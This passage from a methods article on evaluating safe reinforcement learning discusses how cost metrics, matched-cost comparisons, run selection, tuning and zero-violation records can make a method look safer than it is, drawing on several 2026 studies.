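| Point Circle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 74.73 |
| Point Circle | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 182.40 |

On Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC tied on cost rate, but CPO was safer on EMCC and WCSAC was far safer on final cost. On Point Circle, SAC-Lagrangian had about twice the cost rate and more than twice the final cost of TRPO-Lagrangian, but a lower EMCC throughout.

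The Point Circle comparison is weaker than it looks, because the third step of the calculation depends on the number of episodes per rollout. TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per rollout on this task, and SAC-Lagrangian collected one. The highest value among 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value of one, even if the agents behave identically. Suppose one episode in 100 has a violation that lasts half the episode and the others have none. EMCC is then 0.05 with one episode per rollout and 0.5 with 20. The same bias works against CPO on Circle2D, where CPO collected ten episodes per rollout and WCSAC collected one. CPO still had the lower EMCC, so that result is more convincing.

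An agent that ignores the danger altogether can also score well on EMCC. On the first Circle2D level where agents can enter the unsafe zone, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through it. It had the highest cost rate of the five algorithms, and its final cost was 9.39 against a limit of 5. But the direct route kept each violation short, so its EMCC in the last two-thirds of training was the lowest of the five, at 0.22. Eckel and colleagues say readers can spot this by reading EMCC alongside the cost curve, which stayed above the limit.

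### How ending early lowers measured cost

In some tasks an episode ends as soon as the robot falls, which leaves less time for violations. A robot that speeds for 40 steps and falls at step 50 has a cost of 40. A robot that stays up for 1,000 steps and speeds for 100 of them has a cost of 100. The robot that fell has the lower cost per episode, although it was speeding for 80 percent of its steps and the other for only 10 percent.

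Eckel and colleagues saw this on Hopper Velocity. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, a version of SAC that replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a barrier function. TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were also much shorter. EMCC, which divides by episode length, reverses the order, with 0.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.76 for SAC-LB. TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per rollout and SAC-LB one, which may explain some or all of the gap in EMCC. A simpler check is to report average episode length beside cost, or to divide total cost by total steps.

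### Matching the measure to the harm

A method can improve on one cost measure and get worse on another, so "safer" means little unless a paper names the measure and explains why it fits the harm. Average cost fits damage that adds up, such as wear on a joint. Safety probability fits harms where a single event is catastrophic. CVaR fits accidents that vary a lot in severity, if there are enough test episodes to observe the rare ones. Cost rate fits harm during learning, such as when a robot learns around people.

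EMCC suits harms that build up during continuous exposure, such as an overheating motor. It would be a bad measure of collisions with pedestrians, because eight separate one-step collisions in a 50-step episode give a value of 0.02, while one contact lasting eight steps gives 0.16.

Researchers also need to choose the measure before they see the results. With several measures available, many methods will look best on at least one of them, as SB-TRPO and P3O do on Swimmer Velocity. Publishing the return and cost of every test episode would let readers check by calculating the average, safety probability, quantiles and CVaR themselves. Hou and colleagues released these records for BCPPO. Calculating EMCC requires more detailed records, since it depends on the order of safe and unsafe steps within each training episode.

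## Testing whether a method is better or only more cautious

Researchers can usually lower a method's cost, however they measure it, by tightening its cost limit or raising its penalty weight. A new method with a lower cost than the old one may therefore only be more cautious. It counts as progress in safety only if it reaches combinations of reward and cost that the old method can't reach at any setting.

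### Matched cost and matched return

The direct test is to run both methods at several settings and compare their returns at the same cost. Measured costs rarely match, so researchers interpolate by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points and reading off the return at the cost they want.

In the invented example, method A has a policy at (15, 16), but method B has none at a cost of 15. B's nearest policies are (10, 12) and (25, 21), so its return rises by 0.6 per unit of cost between them. At a cost of 15, the line gives 12 + 5 × 0.6 = 15. The same calculation works the other way round, by fixing the return and comparing costs:

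| Comparison | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at a cost of 15 | 16 | 15 | A |
| Return at a cost of 25 | 18.7 | 21 | B |
| Cost at a return of 16 | 15 | 16.7 | A |
| Cost at a return of 20 | 30 | 23.3 | B |

The two lines cross at a cost of 18, with A better from 10 to 18 and B better from 18 to 30. Outside 10 to 30, only one method has results. In a paper introducing B, it would be fair to claim an improvement at costs between 18 and 30, but not in general. Comparing costs at equal return is more useful when the task requires a minimum return, such as a number of deliveries per day.

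Interpolation assumes that the points on the line between two trained policies are achievable, either by training at an intermediate setting or by choosing randomly between the two policies. This assumption can change which method ranks higher. At a cost limit of 12, B's best trained policy earns a reward of 12 and A's earns 10, but on the interpolated lines A leads by 14.2 to 13.2. Training both methods at that cost limit would show which is better there.

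A rougher check is possible without a sweep. Suppose a robot that stands still has no cost and no return. Switching off a robot that runs the old method in one episode out of five then lowers its average cost and return by 20 percent. A new method that lowers cost by 20 percent must lose less than 20 percent of the return to do better than switching the robot off. This is a minimum standard, since sensible retuning of the old method usually does better than that too.

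### A barrier against a plain penalty

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that comes close to the full test. The agents are neural networks trained on many related tasks. They adapt to unfamiliar tasks without further training, using the record of their recent episodes to work out where the goal and the hazards are. In the SafeDarkRoom task, the agent moves around a grid and can see only its own position. Goals and hazards tend to be near the centre in training and near the edge in testing.

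The method changes the probability of each action just before the agent acts. Several small networks predict how much cost the agent will incur in the rest of the episode if it takes that action, and the method uses the highest prediction, Q. Kwon and colleagues compared two ways of using Q:

barrier weight = π × exp(−β × max(0, Q − T))

penalty weight = π × exp(−β × Q)

Here π is the action's original probability, β is the strength of the rule, and T is the agent's remaining cost allowance times a fixed factor. The program then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

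Suppose two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 3. With a strength of 1, the penalty raises the probability of the lower-cost action to 88 percent, whatever the allowance. The barrier leaves both actions at 50 percent if T is 5, because neither cost exceeds T. If T is 2, it raises the probability of the lower-cost action to 73 percent.

Kwon and colleagues trained a network with each rule at a strength of 1, then varied the strength during testing. These are the results as (cost, return):

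| Strength | Penalty | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.043, 0.647) | (1.816, 0.780) |
| 0.5 | (1.972, 0.644) | (1.800, 0.765) |
| 1 | (1.833, 0.633) | (1.750, 0.769) |
| 2 | (1.633, 0.590) | (1.489, 0.593) |
| 5 | (1.379, 0.434) | (1.057, 0.382) |
| 10 | (0.859, 0.128) | (0.948, 0.218) |

At strengths from 0.1 to 1, every barrier result dominates every penalty result. But no barrier result dominates the penalty results at strengths 5 and 10, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that neither rule is best at every strength.

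But a barrier and a penalty of equal strength can differ in caution, because the barrier ignores any cost within the agent's budget. Comparing them at equal cost gives a clearer answer. At a cost of 1.379, the barrier's interpolated return is about 0.54, compared with 0.43 for the penalty. At a cost of 0.948, the returns are 0.22 and 0.18. The barrier has the higher return at every cost that both curves cover, from 0.948 to 1.816. It reaches a return of 0.434 at a cost of about 1.16, which is 16 percent lower than the penalty's cost for the same return.

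This is good evidence that the barrier does more than add caution, but it comes from one task and has no error bars. In a separate experiment on the same task, the standard errors were at most 0.012 for return and 0.066 for cost. If the errors are similar here, the barrier's lead in return at mild strengths is much too large to be noise, but the difference between its highest cost (1.816) and the penalty's cost at a strength of 1 (1.833) could easily be noise.

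It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from the rule itself. At a strength of zero, neither rule would change the agent's actions. Yet at 0.1 the barrier leads by 0.13 in return, about as much as at a strength of 1. Much of the advantage may come from what its network learned during training. That could be a real benefit of training with the barrier or the result of a lucky run. Training several networks with each rule would show which explanation is right.

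In their main experiments, Kwon and colleagues added the barrier to SCARED, an existing method, and tested both over a range of cost limits. The barrier raised average return and lowered average cost on four of five tasks. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, it lowered cost by 81 percent and return by 39 percent. This is a better result than switching the robot off, but neither method dominates the other on this task, and the barrier may only have made the robot more cautious. Retuning SCARED to the same low cost and comparing returns would help to show whether the barrier did more than add caution.

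A longer test shows why cost should be reported with the matching return. On a navigation task with the Car robot, the barrier's cost fell from 1.445 in episode 20 to 0.203 in episode 50, but its return also fell, from 0.911 to 0.039, so the robot had almost stopped reaching its goal.

### When the explanation fails its own test

A method can lower cost for reasons its designers did not intend. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) checked whether this was true of their own method. During training, it uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, to judge pictures of a simulated car. The agent earns a small bonus when the pictures match descriptions of good driving, and the average score for descriptions of danger adjusts the penalty weight. The idea was that a picture might show a crash coming before the simulator records any cost.

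The method was tested in the driving simulator MetaDrive with ten training runs. On the hardest setting, 19.4 percent of its episodes had a cost above 100, four times the limit, compared with 31.6 percent for PPOLag. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. The method's average return was also higher, at −468 compared with −653 for PPOLag.

The danger score can't explain the improvement. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the penalty weight without the score, the weight changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. Averaging the score over a whole batch of episodes also discards the order of events, so even a perfect crash detector could not have given advance warning if its output were averaged this way.

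They then tested whether the individual scores could predict collisions in a car-racing task, comparing the 1 to 40 steps before a collision with other steps. They measured the chance that a step shortly before a collision has a higher score than another step, where 50 percent means no relationship. For the danger score, this chance was 35 to 46 percent after adjusting for differences between episodes, so the score tended to be lower before a collision, when it should have been higher.

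The score for good driving also fell, at 32 to 47 percent. Tetteh and Fleming's argument is weaker where they count this as further evidence against anticipation, because a useful warning would also lower this score and so reduce the agent's bonus just before a crash. They also did not run the timing test on MetaDrive, where the improvement occurred. The method may therefore give some warning through the bonus, but nobody has shown that it does.

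Some of the improvement may come from driving less. In 28.6 percent of the new method's episodes, the car incurred no cost and had a return below 20, compared with 5.2 percent for PPOLag. Without those episodes, the rate of very high cost is about 27 percent for the new method and 33 percent for PPOLag, and roughly half of the improvement disappears. Average return doesn't help much here, because a parked car would have a return of about zero, which is higher than either method's average.

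The result also didn't carry over to other settings. On the easiest setting, the share of episodes with very high cost rose from 14.0 to 32.7 percent, though each method had only three training runs. When Tetteh and Fleming trained the same method again on the hardest setting, the share differed by 8.2 points between the two sets of runs, two-thirds of the improvement they had found.

### How the luckiest runs make a front

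Training the same method twice can give very different policies, as Spoor and colleagues found on HalfCheetah. If researchers pick the best of many runs, they partly pick the luckiest. For normally distributed results, the best run is expected to exceed the true average by this much:

| Number of runs | Excess of the best run, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
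| 25 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose two identical methods have an average return of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, at the same cost. The best of five runs of one method would return about 22.3, and the best of 25 runs of the other about 23.9, so the method with more runs would seem better by 1.6.

Drawing a Pareto front automatically selects for luck in both return and cost. A run stays on the front if it was lucky enough in either one, so the front lies further towards the top left than the method's typical results, and the gap grows with more runs. The front can also suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist. If a researcher trains one setting 25 times, and the noise in return is unrelated to the noise in cost, an average of 3.8 runs will be undominated. A line joining them looks like a trade-off curve from cautious to reckless, although every run had the same setting.

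Zhao and colleagues charted the best of five runs for each algorithm, which favours algorithms with erratic results even when all have the same number of runs. On the Hopper task with two objectives, the two best versions of their method had average hypervolumes of 3.68 and 3.47 (in tens of millions), with spreads of 0.27 and 0.44. If the spreads are standard deviations, the expected best of five runs is 3.99 for the first version and 3.98 for the second, so the difference nearly vanishes.

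Zhao and colleagues also report averages over all five runs, so their conclusions don't depend on those charts. They let every algorithm keep the same number of policies (200 on tasks with two objectives), so their method's lead isn't due to a larger collection of policies.

### Weak baselines and settings chosen on the test

Unequal tuning can also make a new method look better than it is. In CRAX, changing one setting tripled PPOLag's return on Point Push. If researchers try 25 configurations of a new method but run the old one at its default settings, the new method may score higher only because it was tuned more.

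Tetteh and Fleming show how much the choice of baseline can matter. On the racing task, 8.0 percent of their method's episodes had a cost above 100, compared with 2.5 percent for a version of PPOLag with closely matched settings and 18.3 percent for a version with a different number of updates and a different initial penalty weight. Their method therefore looks 5.5 percentage points worse than the first version and 10.3 points better than the second. They treat the comparison as uninformative, partly because no car completed any of the track's seven stages and cost mostly reflected how far the cars had moved.

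Researchers can also give a method an unfair advantage by choosing its settings on the tasks they use for the final comparison. If they try eight penalty weights on those tasks and report the best one, they are selecting partly for luck.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this with a rule fixed in advance. Their method, A-Lag, builds on Safe AD, which learns to imitate recorded episodes and takes the cost limit as an input. A-Lag adds a penalty weight and adjusts it after each episode, much as Lagrangian methods do during training. The weight needs an upper bound, so they tried eight fixed weights between 0.3 and 1,000 on training tasks. The bound was the largest weight up to which return stayed above 75 percent of its value without a penalty. They then compared the methods on separate test tasks, with these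 results as (cost, return):

| Task | Safe AD | A-Lag | Change in cost | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | (3.85, 0.894) | (3.45, 0.832) | −10% | −7% |
| PointGoal | (10.04, 0.173) | (9.69, 0.164) | −3% | −5% |
| CarGoal | (14.77, 0.489) | (11.80, 0.461) | −20% | −6% |
| HalfCheetah | (3.70, 206.7) | (3.59, 218.5) | −3% | +6% |
| Ant | (5.55, 350.9) | (4.08, 286.4) | −26% | −18% |

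Selection on the test tasks can't explain these differences, but A-Lag being more cautious still could. A-Lag had a lower cost on all five tasks and a lower return on four. On three of those four, it did better than switching the robot off for part of the time would, and on PointGoal it did slightly worse. Safe AD takes the cost limit as an input, so a matched comparison could give it stricter limits until its cost fell to A-Lag's level.

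Kwon and colleagues also ran A-Lag with its penalty weight held at zero, which makes its policy training the same as Safe AD's. On Ant, this version had a cost of 3.54 and a return of 289.0, which were 36 percent and 18 percent lower than Safe AD's, although the two should differ only by chance in training. With the penalty on, the cost rose to 4.08. The apparent gain in safety on Ant therefore didn't come from the penalty, and may be due to chance, as there were only three training runs.

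The other baseline in the study, CDT, almost never found the goal in DarkRoom. This is weak evidence against CDT, because Kwon and colleagues trained it with the settings they used for their own method and fed it the return and cost targets differently from the original CDT.

### Fairer comparisons

The simplest way to correct for selection is to test the chosen policies again. Researchers can use one batch of episodes to decide which policies are on the front, then measure cost and return on new episodes and plot only the new measurements. Suppose half the variance in the scores of 25 policies is measurement noise and half is real. The policy that scores highest in the first test will be about two standard deviations above average at first and about one in the new test.

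New episodes correct for luck in measurement but not in training. They are enough for a company that wants to deploy one particular policy, but showing that a method reliably produces good policies requires new training runs with the chosen settings.

Reports should also give confidence intervals on both axes, because a tiny difference on either one can put a method on the front, as happened with BCPPO in tests by Hou and colleagues.

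An interval used to support a claim about a method should reflect the variation between training runs. In DarkRoom, Kwon and colleagues calculated an interval for the difference in cost between A-Lag and Safe AD by resampling the test tasks, and it excluded zero. But the differences in the three pairs of training runs were −0.57, +0.09 and −0.73, so the next pair could easily show no improvement. Tetteh and Fleming resampled the training runs instead.

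A comparison based on very few runs can't settle much. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six results between the two methods, so even if every run of the new method beats every run of the old one, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20.

*Attainment surfaces* show how much whole fronts vary between random seeds. Researchers train a method at all its settings with one seed, draw the front, and repeat this with other seeds. For any point on the chart, they calculate the share of seeds that produced a policy at least as good on both cost and return. The 50 percent surface is the edge of the region where this share is at least half.

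Suppose five seeds give best returns of 14, 15, 16, 17 and 22 at a cost limit of 20. The best seed's front would show 22. The 50 percent surface is at 16, because three of the five seeds reached that return, and the 100 percent surface is at 14, which all five reached. If a new method's 50 percent surface lies above the old one's over some range of costs, its typical results are better there. The surface needs no penalty weight or reference point, but different parts of it may come from different seeds.

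Extra tuning can still give one method an advantage, so each should get the same number of configurations, training steps and seeds, including those used in discarded runs. If one method already has 25 runs and the other has five, researchers can repeatedly draw five of the 25 at random and average the results. It also helps to choose settings on separate tasks, as Kwon and colleagues did for A-Lag.

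### How much a clean record proves

Sometimes a method has no violations in testing. If episodes are independent and each has probability p of a violation, the chance of none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The data rule out a value of p at 95 percent confidence if this chance is below 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest value not ruled out, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

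| Episodes without a violation | Violation rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | above 13.9% |
| 100 | above 3.0% |
| 1,000 | above 0.3% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |

Hou and colleagues tested each policy over 20 episodes. A policy that commits a violation in one episode out of eight could plausibly complete 20 episodes without one. Ruling out violation rates above one in a million would take about three million episodes without a violation.

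Comparisons between two good methods are just as uncertain. Suppose one method has no violations in 100 episodes and another has two. If both methods have the same true violation rate, and two violations occur in the 200 episodes, the chance that both come from the second method is still about one in four.

The bound also assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble the conditions the robot will meet. Tetteh and Fleming's 500 episodes on the hardest MetaDrive setting came from ten policies driving the same 50 scenarios, all from the pool used in training. Those episodes contain much less information about new roads than episodes from 500 different scenarios would.

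The bound also fails when researchers select a policy because it had no violations in testing. Suppose 25 policies each have a true violation rate of 3 percent, and each drives 100 test episodes. Any one of them has about a 5 percent chance of finishing with no violations, but the chance that at least one does is about 70 percent. A researcher who reports only that policy would wrongly conclude that its rate is below 3 percent, and needs to test it on another 100 episodes before using the bound.
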